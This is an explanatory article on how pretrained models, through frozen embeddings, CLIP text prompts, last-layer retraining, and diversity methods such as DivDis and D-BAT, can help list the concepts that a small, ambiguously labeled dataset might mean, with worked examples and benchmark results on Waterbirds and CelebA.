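# Using Pretrained Models to List the Concepts a Small Labeled Dataset Could Mean

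## What is an ambiguous training set, and why look to a pretrained model for its possible meanings?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Usually a person labels some examples, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The person wants the classifier to learn a concept, which is a rule that determines whether any given input belongs to a category. A few labeled examples rarely determine a single concept. When two or more concepts fit every label but classify some other inputs differently, the training set is ambiguous, and more training on the same examples will not remove the ambiguity. One proposed remedy is to use a pretrained model, a large network already trained on many images or texts, to list the competing concepts.

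The standard example is a story about tanks. As people usually tell it, researchers trained a neural network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network sorted the researchers' own photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers' tank pictures all came from sunny days and the empty ones from cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

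This almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back decades, and they conflict on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were Soviet, American or plywood, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. None leads back to a primary source. The story probably began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that the network on show had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion.

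The same essay argues that the story exaggerates a real problem. Training procedures now routinely brighten, darken and recolor pictures at random, and large datasets draw on so many photographers and places that a cheap trick rarely works throughout. That is fair, but both remedies add information that the original labels lacked. An engineer who brightens a picture and keeps its label has already decided that brightness is not the point. Where nobody has made that decision, the failure does occur. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, recount the case of a classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays and was in fact detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat it. (The tank dataset now exists too, since Leask, Armstrong and Gorman built one on purpose.)

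Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the tank story to define an "inductive ambiguity", in which more than one simple concept fits the data, even if some are much simpler than others, and the task is to find out which one the user intended. "Camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pixels" all fit the tank photographs. "Bright pixels" is by far the simplest, so a learner that always prefers the simplest rule will settle on it. According to Arbital, the learner should instead notice that several rules are plausible and ask the user which one they meant.

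Asking the user questions may not reveal the intended concept. In a long line of computer science work, a learner asks a person about borderline cases to find a concept's boundary with as few questions as possible. Suppose such a learner has already settled on brightness. It generates meaningless pixel patterns of medium brightness and asks whether they are tanks. The baffled user answers no each time, and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures count. All its questions refined the wrong concept, when it should have asked about a tank under clouds.

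Ambiguity is also different from novelty, which is how unlike the training data an input is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to handle novelty, out-of-distribution detection, in which a program scores each input and rejects those above a threshold. A photograph of a lamplit living room is novel to the tank classifier but not ambiguous, because it contains neither a tank nor sun, so both concepts give "no". A tank on a cloudy day is ambiguous even though nothing in the picture is unfamiliar, because the two concepts give different answers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how easily ambiguity and novelty are confused. Many detectors measure how uncertain a classifier is about which label to give, but a network trained only on cats and dogs can label an airplane with confidence and give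 uncertain predictions for an ordinary picture.

### Sixteen objects and four labels

A toy example shows the difficulty. Each object has four attributes with two possible values: shape (square or circle), color (red or blue), size (large or small) and texture (striped or plain). There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible objects, and someone labels four of them.

| Object | Label | Rule "red" | Rule "square" |
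|---|---|---|---|
| Large striped red square | yes | yes | yes |
| Small plain red square | yes | yes | yes |
| Large plain blue circle | no | no | no |
| Small striped blue circle | no | no | no |
| Any red circle | none | yes | no |
| Any blue square | none | no | yes |

If any rule is allowed, a concept is a choice of yes or no for each of the 16 objects, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. The four labels fix four of the choices and leave 12 open, so 2^12 = 4,096 concepts fit the data perfectly. For any unlabeled object, exactly half of these give yes and half give no, so a learner that considered all of them would have to call every unlabeled object ambiguous. Each further label would halve the number of remaining concepts but reveal nothing about the objects still unlabeled, so the person would end up labeling all 16.

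If we allow only rules that use a single attribute, there are eight: red, blue, square, circle, large, small, striped and plain. Only "red" and "square" fit all the labels. "Large", for example, fails because one of the positive objects is small, and "striped" fails because one is plain. The two remaining rules agree on four of the twelve unlabeled objects and disagree on the other eight, the red circles and the blue squares. Any one of those eight is a disambiguating example, an input whose label rules out a candidate, so labeling a single red circle would be enough to decide between the two rules.

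The labels were the same in both counts. The ambiguity shrank to one short question because someone supplied a list of attributes and a limit on how to use them. If rules may also join attributes with "and" or "or", then "red and square" and "red or square" fit too. That makes four candidates, which two questions can separate, one about a red circle and one about a blue square.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* does the same arithmetic at a larger scale, with an example adapted from a textbook. Describing days by sky, temperature, humidity and wind gives 24 kinds of day, and so 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts of a good day for tennis. Only 109 of these can be expressed as rules that, for each attribute, either require one value or ignore the attribute. With forty binary attributes there are more than a trillion possible examples, and a fully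 general learner would need to see all of them. A learner restricted to such rules could manage with about 64, provided that each example halved the number of remaining rules. But it can find the right concept only if one of its rules expresses it. "Play when it is sunny or warm" fits Yudkowsky's sample data but is not among the 109 rules.

Whether a training set is ambiguous depends on which concepts count as possible. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether language models can state the rule behind a set of labeled examples. A model that names the wrong rule may have reasoned badly, or the examples may have fit several rules. To exclude the second explanation, they used attributes with known levels and known ways of combining them, gave the models 100 or 200 examples, and checked that only one concept in the permitted class fit. Four open models, of 24 to 72 billion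 parameters, still often predicted new labels accurately while failing to state the concept. They typically added irrelevant attributes. All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat accurate predictions as proof that a learner has the intended concept, even when only one permitted concept fits the data.

### Getting an inventory for photographs

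Many features can fit the labels in an image dataset, because images do not come with a list of attributes. Stuart Armstrong, who researches this problem at the company Aligned AI, gives an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Each image shows one handwritten digit above another. Images with two zeros are labeled "zero", and images with two ones are labeled "one". People immediately see that the label could depend on the top digit or the bottom one. But the upper left curve of a zero also separates the two classes, as does every other piece of every stroke, so hundreds of features fit the labels. Armstrong calls narrowing them to two "a human judgment of what features are important".

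Armstrong suggests that unlabeled data can replace some of that judgment. A learner that sees many images with a zero above a one has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate things, while one that sees the left and right halves of digits vary independently has reason to split the images differently. The choice depends on which features vary independently in the world, and a learner can discover this without labels.

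A pretrained model has been trained on widely varied data, including tanks in all sorts of weather and sunny days without tanks, so it may already represent tanks and sunny weather as separate concepts. The proposal is therefore to take the concepts the model has learned as candidates, check which of them fit the small labeled set, and show those to a person. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the related point, in a comment on the Arbital article, that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably work out what was going on and could predict what a human would say about two rival classifications. Christiano thought the open problem was more the system's motivation to ask than its ability to infer this.

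The resulting list must include the intended concept (coverage) and be short enough for a person to read or to cut down with a handful of questions. These requirements conflict because the easiest way to improve coverage is to add concepts. A list of 4,096 candidates covers everything but is too long to be useful.

How badly they conflict depends on why each concept fits the labels. Some concepts fit by luck. Suppose the inventory holds 10,000 concepts, each true of half of all inputs and unrelated to the intended one. Each matches four labels with probability 1/16, so about 625 will fit by accident. With twenty labels, the expected number falls to about 0.01. Lucky matches are therefore a problem of very small datasets, and a few more labels of the same kind will remove them. Sunshine in the tank photographs, however, matches the label on every example because of how the pictures were taken.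 A thousand more pictures taken the same way would leave it on the list, so a person needs to see candidates like this one.

Coverage has a precise counterpart in older theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, made ambiguity detection a research topic in the agenda by Taylor et al. (2016), which asks how a system could notify people when the training data leave a new input's classification largely open. A talk on the agenda, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), explains it through a framework known as "Knows What It Knows", or KWIK, learning. It works as a game:

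- Someone picks a true rule h* from a set of hypotheses H. The rule assigns each input a probability that a human would label it "yes".
- Inputs arrive one at a time. For each, the learner either predicts the probability or declares the input ambiguous, in which case it gets to see a label.
- A prediction that misses by more than a tolerance ε loses the game. The learner's aim is to avoid losing without declaring ambiguity too often.

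The winning method is to keep every hypothesis that has done well so far and declare an input ambiguous whenever two of them differ on it by more than ε. This succeeds with high probability if H is a small finite set or a family of linear rules with few dimensions. It also assumes that h* is in H. MIRI counts that assumption among the framework's main problems, because hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the universe is too large to fit. A labeler's concept of a tank is much smaller than the universe, so there is some reason to hope that a large inventory will contain it. If the inventory does not contain it, the questioning can still end with a single wrong answer.

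### Embeddings, linear heads and CLIP

A pretrained model represents this inventory as numbers. Each layer of the network turns a photograph into a new set of numbers, and the vector near the end, typically several hundred numbers long, is the photograph's embedding. Training gives nearby embeddings to inputs the model has learned to treat alike. These groupings may not match human categories. Google DeepMind (2025) published two maps of a vision model's representations of many kinds of object. The first had no visible organization. The researchers then adjusted the model to match human judgments of similarity more closely, and in the second map animals, food and furniture formed separate clusters.

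Engineers often leave the pretrained network exactly as it is and use its embeddings as fixed inputs to something much smaller. The embeddings are then called frozen features, and the small part on top is usually a linear head. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the head computes

score(x) = w · φ(x) + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive score counts as "yes". Training only this part (linear probing, or last-layer retraining) is cheap and needs few examples. Each choice of weights w picks out a direction in the space of embeddings, and each direction gives a candidate concept.

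The sixteen objects show what such a head does with ambiguous labels. We can write each object as four numbers, with +1 for square and −1 for circle, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and so on for size and texture. A weight of 1 on color and 0 elsewhere gives the rule "red", and a weight of 1 on shape and 0 elsewhere gives "square". Standard training prefers small weights, so it instead puts equal weight on color and shape, which cancel on a red circle to give a score of exactly zero. This zero depends on the network representing color and shape at the same scale. If the network represents color three times as strongly, as +3 and −3, the smallest weights that give all four examples a score of at least 1 in the right direction are 0.1 on shape and 0.3 on color. A red square then scores 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and a red circle scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. The head now classifies red circles as "yes" with almost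 as high a score as red squares, though the labels are just as ambiguous as before. One trained head is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts fit the labels.

Directions in an embedding have no names. OpenAI's CLIP model offers a way to attach words to them, so it recurs throughout this area of research. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Each training step used 32,768 images, each with its own text, which allow just over a billion pairings. Training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the true pairs and lowered it for all the others.

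After that, sorting images into categories requires no labeled images. The user writes "A photo of a tank." and "A photo of a forest.", the text network turns both into vectors, and each image is assigned to the category whose vector is nearer. Radford and colleagues point out that this is itself a linear classifier, with weights that come from a description instead of from examples. Someone with the tank photographs can therefore train one linear classifier on the labels, write others in words ("a photo taken on a sunny day"), and check whether the written ones fit the labels too.

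Radford and colleagues also found that, across 20 datasets, heads built from category names alone did as well on average as heads trained on four labeled images per category. The number of labeled images needed to match the names ranged from less than one per category to an estimated 184, with a median of 5.4. Their explanation is that words specify a concept directly, whereas with examples "many different hypotheses can be consistent with the data", especially when there is only one image and it has many things in it. They consider this likely but did not test it separately. Some of the gap may be noise, since four images per category is little data for fitting several hundred weights.

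Words can be ambiguous. "Crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and the text network cannot distinguish the two without more context. CLIP was also weak at counting objects, reading satellite images and recognizing tumors in lymph nodes, so descriptions in those areas may yield poor heads. Researchers still use CLIP as a source of concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies classifiers that first predict named concepts and then predict the final label from them. In one experiment, the image features come from a frozen CLIP network, and CLIP also supplies the concept labels that people would otherwise provide. The paper describes these labels as noisy and, in practice, often incomplete.

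### Concept extrapolation

Generating several readings of the data and then choosing among them is part of a broader program that Armstrong and colleagues call concept extrapolation. Franklin and colleagues define it as taking a concept from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. They argue that human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features, and that these correlations eventually break down, which they call model splintering. For example, doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Patients now survive having their hearts stopped and replaced, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

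In a small labeled dataset, the bundle is whatever features happened to vary together. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass. It may learn to tell white from green, the simplest difference available, and fail when the animals change habitat. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is a training set of smiling faces with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". When the system is then given a smiling face marked "sad", it should produce two possible interpretations of its training data, one based on the expression and one based on the text.

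On this view, a system succeeds if the right hypothesis is among its candidates, because a person's feedback can then pick it out. This is much easier than getting the concept right unaided. Armstrong's hardest example is a system that has learned from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is "videos of happy people", and a system that pursued it would fill the world with videos. "Actual people being happy" fits less well, but Armstrong expects any system with a decent model of the world to rank it far above an arbitrary alternative such as stock prices. If so, a search that continued slightly past the best-fitting hypothesis would find it. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and has not proved it.

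Sometimes there may be no single right answer. In another of Armstrong's examples, the early concept of temperature has two legitimate successors: the physicist's quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Someone who labeled days "hot" and "cold" before anyone had drawn that distinction did not mean either one specifically, so a system that asks which they intended is in effect asking them to choose.

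## Do pretrained features already contain the concepts the labels leave open?

A pretrained model can offer a person a choice between two concepts only if its features represent both. Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In about 95% of the training pictures the bird matches its surroundings, so "waterbird" and "water in the background" both fit nearly all the labels. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the labeler meant.

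Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the size of each group:

| Group | Training pictures | Validation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

This training set is not strictly ambiguous, because 240 mismatched pictures contradict the background rule, but a classifier that used only the background would still get 95% of the training labels right. In the validation and test sets, which researchers hold back from training, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so the background rule would score 50% overall and 0% on the mismatched groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

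### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that fails on the mismatched pictures has nevertheless learned to represent the birds. They called their procedure deep feature reweighting:

1. Take ResNet-50, a network pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tune it, which means training all its layers further, on the Waterbirds training set.
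2. Freeze the network and record its embedding of every picture.
3. Discard the last layer, the linear head that turned embeddings into answers.
4. Draw a balanced set from the validation pictures, with 133 from each group and 532 in all.
5. Fit a new linear head to the bird labels of those 532 pictures, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random draws and average the weights.

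Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had helped on the matched pictures. The method also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize blond hair and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men.

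When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on balanced validation pictures, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. Those pictures were too few to teach a network about birds, so most of what the new head used must have come from the frozen features. The researchers concluded that the original network had learned both the bird and the background, and that its old head had put too much weight on the background.

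### Were both concepts in the features?

The most direct test of that conclusion comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who fine-tuned a network on a fully confounded version of Waterbirds, with every picture whose bird and background didn't match removed. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 94.0% without any retraining, about as good as a network trained on balanced data (94.7%).

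They also reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the distraction. With full confounding, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the two tasks have identical labels. Worst-group accuracy was again poor, at 36.1%, and again rose, to 92.7%, when they removed the birds from the images. Training on one set of ambiguous labels had therefore produced features for both concepts, but a head that followed neither consistently.

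Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds +a or −a to the score for "waterbird", and the background adds +b or −b. A waterbird on water then scores a + b, and a waterbird on land scores a − b. Take two heads, one with a = 2 and b = 3, the other with a = 3 and b = 2. Both give a waterbird on water a score of 5, and they also agree on every other picture where the bird matches the background. For a waterbird on land, the first gives −1, which is wrong, and the second gives +1, which is right. Labels on matched pictures therefore constrain only the sum of a and b, and constraining the difference requires a mismatched picture.

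But a successful new head is weaker evidence than it seems. Kirichenko and colleagues also used a dataset called Dominoes, where each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, showing either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half determines the label. With full confounding, networks trained from random starting weights relied only on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a new head fitted to balanced data on top of these networks could separate the 7s from the 9s with 99% accuracy.

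As a control, they trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted new heads for the bottom halves, which those networks had never seen. The heads reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. For the clothes and vehicles, this was about as good as with networks trained on whole pictures with full confounding. A network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 evidently has general features for strokes and outlines, which a head can combine to recognize coats once it is given labels. A new head's success therefore shows that the features carry enough information to build the concept, but it does not show that the network had already singled out that concept, as a list of candidates would require.

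### Features that never saw the ambiguous labels

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds exposes a network to the labels whose meaning is in doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this exposure, so we can separate the effect of pretraining on the features from the effect of the ambiguous data. All figures below are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

| What the network had trained on | Original head | New head, balanced data |
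|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds with 95% matched | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds with 100% matched | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet only | none | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only, 95% matched | 6.9% | 53.9% |

A head trained on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but not trained on Waterbirds, did almost as well as the best head, while a network without pretraining did badly. Nearly all of the bird concept therefore came from ImageNet. This is encouraging for using pretrained models as a source of candidate concepts, but Waterbirds is a favorable case because ImageNet's thousand categories include dozens of kinds of bird.

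On CelebA, ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, and a network trained only on CelebA gave 85.0%. ImageNet's classes don't distinguish people by hair color, and CelebA has more than 160,000 training pictures, while Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave the best result on both datasets. Someone with only a handful of labels for an unusual concept doesn't have a large training set, and the pretrained features may lack the concept too (a later section covers this case).

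Fine-tuning can also weaken the features for some candidate concepts. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on colored digits. When color and digit were unrelated, its worst-group accuracy was 94.5%. When color matched the label on every example, accuracy fell to 0%, and fitting a new head to balanced data raised it to only 77.3%. Color was enough to get every training label right, so better shape features would have done little to lower the training loss. A model that never saw the ambiguous labels cannot lose a candidate in this way, which is a reason to use its features for listing concepts even when fine-tuned features give a slightly better classifier.

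Vision-language models such as CLIP are usually used in this frozen state. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested whether their embeddings also separate objects from backgrounds. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes and compared each scene's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. The cosine similarity averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, in versions of similar size. Networks trained only on ImageNet categories scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Embeddings of natural images point in broadly similar directions, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute figures. These differences suggest that CLIP and SigLIP 2 embed a scene roughly as an object plus a background, more so than ordinary classifiers do.

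### Other layers, and features that mix concepts

Deep feature reweighting uses only the embedding just before the last layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) freezes trained networks and fits a separate linear head to the output of each earlier layer. One experiment fits the heads only to the original, unbalanced training data. The table compares worst-group accuracies for the embedding just before the last layer and the best earlier layer. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious features.

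| Dataset | Usual embedding | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

These gains depended on validation data as well as the unbalanced labels. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer by its accuracy on validation pictures, many of them mismatched, so their choice used extra information about the intended concept. Without that information, a user would have one head per layer and no way to tell which to trust.

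With plenty of balanced data for fitting the heads, the difference between the earlier layer and the usual embedding almost disappeared on Waterbirds (94.0% and 93.9%) but was still 6.3 percentage points on MultiCelebA. The earlier layers had their largest leads when balanced data were limited to 3% or less of the held-out pictures, at 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27 on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh suggest that the final features are too specialized to the training data. In the CelebA networks, the final layer placed new pictures from the rare groups unusually far from the training pictures of the same groups, and earlier layers did this much less.

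The best layer also varied by dataset. A method that lists concepts using only the final embedding may therefore miss one that the network represents well a few layers earlier, or need many more labels to find it.

Concepts can also become mixed within a single layer. Networks like ResNet compute each feature at every position in a picture and then average the results, a step called global average pooling. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) studied how this affects pictures from the car-and-truck version of Dominoes, which combine one of ten kinds of object with a digit that usually matches the label. They swapped the object half of a picture for another picture's and measured how much the network's output changed, then did the same with the digit half. The object's share of the total change would be 100% for a classifier that ignored the digit.

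The object's share was 69.9% for the original network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. Many individual features responded to the object in one place and to the digit in another. The averaging merged the two responses into one number, so the new head had to keep or discard both. Chew and Wang replaced the averaging with a small attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position. They trained it together with the head on balanced data, and the share rose to 95.2%. When they trained the same kind of module to read the digit instead, the object's share fell to 6.1%.

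So the frozen network contained both concepts in a separable form, one step before the embedding that most methods use. The attention module relies on the concepts appearing in different parts of the image. On colored digits, where shape and color occupy the same pixels, it did no better than ordinary last-layer retraining.

### The new labels make the choice

If last-layer retraining favored the intended concept even without balanced labels, we could use it to resolve ambiguity without collecting them. Some earlier results suggested this might work. In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data, which they called a "free lunch".

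Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, tried to explain it. They first hypothesized that, late in training, the embeddings of each class may bunch tightly around the class average, an effect known as neural collapse. The common groups dominate that average, so the original head would be biased toward them. The embeddings of held-out pictures, which the network has not trained on, would not be bunched. Gradient descent would then move the new head toward the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap between the classes and might depend less on the background.

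The experiments supported neither part. A measure of bunching that should approach zero did not do so on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The new heads had not reached the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3.

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group within each class. They set it to values from 0.05 to 1.0, separately for the data that trained the network and the data that trained the new head. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out data to the networks trained in the ordinary way.

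Retraining gave a clear gain only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the original training data, and a loss when they had a lower one. For each held-out ratio, Hill and colleagues also correlated the worst-group accuracy of the retrained heads with that of ordinary training:

| Dataset | Task and spurious feature | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird; background | 0.90 to 0.96 |
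| CivilComments | toxic online comments; mention of a social group | above 0.99 |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another; negation words | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| CelebA | blond hair; gender | 0.35 to 0.93 |

Each of these coefficients is based on only a few ratios, and the CelebA results are uneven. A simpler comparison provides better evidence. When the datasets kept their natural group proportions, with no balancing, retraining on held-out data with the same proportions did no better than ordinary training on any of the four datasets, within the variation between runs.

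The improvement on Waterbirds also has an ordinary explanation. The earlier experiments took their held-out pictures from the validation set, where half of the birds are on the "wrong" background. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, needs no background labels. It gives extra weight to held-out pictures that the original network got wrong, and when the network has relied on the background, many of those pictures show birds on the "wrong" one. Hill and colleagues describe this as balancing the groups implicitly. The user doesn't have to name the spurious feature, but the held-out set must still contain some of these mismatched pictures.

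### Selecting a concept and listing concepts

Last-layer retraining returns one classifier, for whichever concept the new labels mark. Balanced bird labels produce a bird classifier, and labeling the background instead would produce a background classifier. The method therefore helps someone who already knows the alternatives. To build the balanced set in deep feature reweighting, a person must sort pictures by both bird and background, so they must already have thought of the background as a rival concept. The procedure would not warn a user who had not thought of it.

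Checking which heads fit the labels is not enough to produce a list either. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a linear head can fit almost any labeling of 532 pictures, including a random one. The bird head is notable because it also works on new pictures. With only ten labels, far more heads fit, so a listing method needs a way to pick out the few that matter.

Retraining the head on fully confounded data can't select between the concepts, because the two mismatched groups are empty and no subsetting or reweighting can balance them. The 89.9% in the earlier table is not an exception. The network had trained only on matched pictures, but Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new head to a balanced set that included mismatched ones.

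Zaazou and Thomas tested linear heads on frozen CLIP embeddings when the head is also trained only on confounded labels. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% when 95% of the birds matched their backgrounds and 24.5% when all of them did. For SigLIP 2, it fell from 67.4% to 21.9%. CLIP's average accuracy in the fully confounded case was 62.4% on a balanced test set, not far above the 50% that a pure background rule would score. Deep feature reweighting on CLIP reached 91.3% with 95% matched data. They left that method out of the fully confounded test because it is known to fail without mismatched examples.

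Two kinds of extra information can fill the gap. Someone can label a few mismatched pictures, which active learning, discussed later, can help find. Or someone can decide in advance that a certain feature does not matter, as Zaazou and Thomas did with backgrounds. They cut out objects, pasted each one onto many random backgrounds, and averaged CLIP's embeddings of these images to get a single target vector for the object. They then trained the network to produce that vector on any background. An ordinary linear head on the new features, fitted to fully confounded Waterbirds labels, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%.

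The labels in that experiment were as ambiguous as before, and the researchers chose between the two candidate concepts themselves when they randomized the backgrounds. Their training also made the network worse at recognizing scenes. That is reasonable for a bird classifier, but it weakens the features for the other candidate. If the labeler had meant "water", a list drawn from the new features would be more likely to omit it than a list drawn from the original ones.

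## How can several different classifiers be trained on the same features and labels?

Listing candidate concepts requires several classifiers that fit the same labels but follow different concepts, without anyone naming those concepts first. Training a network several times from different random starting points rarely achieves this, because every copy tends to learn the easiest rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested this approach on fully confounded Waterbirds, in which every bird matches its background. Averaging two separately trained networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and using a few extra labels to pick the better one gave 36.0%.

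The paper's own method, DivDis, reached 82.4% with two classifiers and the same few labels. The difference comes from also training on unlabeled pictures, with a loss that makes the classifiers' predictions differ on them.

### Heads that answer independently

For the tank photographs, DivDis would need the labeled pictures (tanks in sunshine, empty forests under cloud) and a second, unlabeled collection that includes some tanks under cloud and some sunny empty forests. Nobody has to say which are which. A single network computes the features and several linear heads, usually two, turn them into answers. Training adjusts the network and the heads together to minimize

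Σᵢ fit(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ balance(i),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user chooses.

- fit(i) is the ordinary training loss of head i on the labeled examples, so every head has to reproduce the labels.
- MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabeled inputs. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, and equals the sum of p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] over the four possible pairs of answers a and b. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent.
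- balance(i) compares the share of "yes" answers from head i on the unlabeled inputs with a share set in advance, often the share in the labeled data. This optional term stops a head from answering "yes" to everything.

Lee and colleagues point out that if the heads were rewarded for disagreeing, one head could copy another and reverse its answers on the unlabeled inputs. The two would disagree on every one of those inputs while relying on the same feature. Penalizing mutual information rules this out, as the following figures show for two heads that each answer "yes" half the time.

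| Second head's answers | Agreement with first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first head's | 100% | 1 bit |
| Reversed | 0% | 1 bit |
| Independent | 50% | 0 bits |

A loss based on mutual information can also distinguish between pairs of rules that would score the same if the loss only counted disagreements. Suppose the sixteen objects from the first section are the unlabeled data. "Red" and "square" disagree on the eight red circles and blue squares, and their mutual information is zero because knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. "Red and square" and "red or square" also fit the labels and disagree on the same eight objects, but their mutual information is about 0.12 bits because any object that satisfies the first rule also satisfies the second. The loss is therefore lower for the two single-attribute rules.

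Lee and colleagues first tested DivDis on points in a plane, labeled only in two opposite quadrants, where classifying by either coordinate gives the same answer. The two heads started out alike, then came to use different coordinates. With twenty heads, the decision boundaries covered the whole range of straight lines that fit the labels.

On fully confounded Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four extra labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining with 128. DivDis uses the extra labels only to choose between two trained classifiers, which takes far less information than fitting a new one. However, the unlabeled pictures suited DivDis because they came from the ordinary validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. A bird classifier and a background classifier would agree on half of these pictures, as expected of two independent, balanced classifiers.

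### How often should the classifiers disagree?

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time, but they did use plain disagreement. They train one model in the ordinary way and then train another to fit the same labels while contradicting it on unlabeled inputs. If the models give "yes" probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty for each unlabeled input is

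−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer separately. When both models give 0.9, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the new model gives 0.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified setting. If color and shape both match every label, the existing model uses only color, and the unlabeled data contain the combinations of color and shape missing from the labeled data, then the best new model uses only shape. In an experiment on digits whose color always matched the label during training, a model trained the ordinary way was 12.3% accurate once the colors were random, while a model trained with D-BAT was 90.2% accurate.

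D-BAT's results depended on the unlabeled images. On the car-and-truck version of Dominoes, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabeled images also showed cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that the method fails if the labeled and unlabeled images are too easy to tell apart. If a different camera took the unlabeled tank pictures, for example, a model could recognize the camera and reverse its answers on those pictures without learning anything about tanks.

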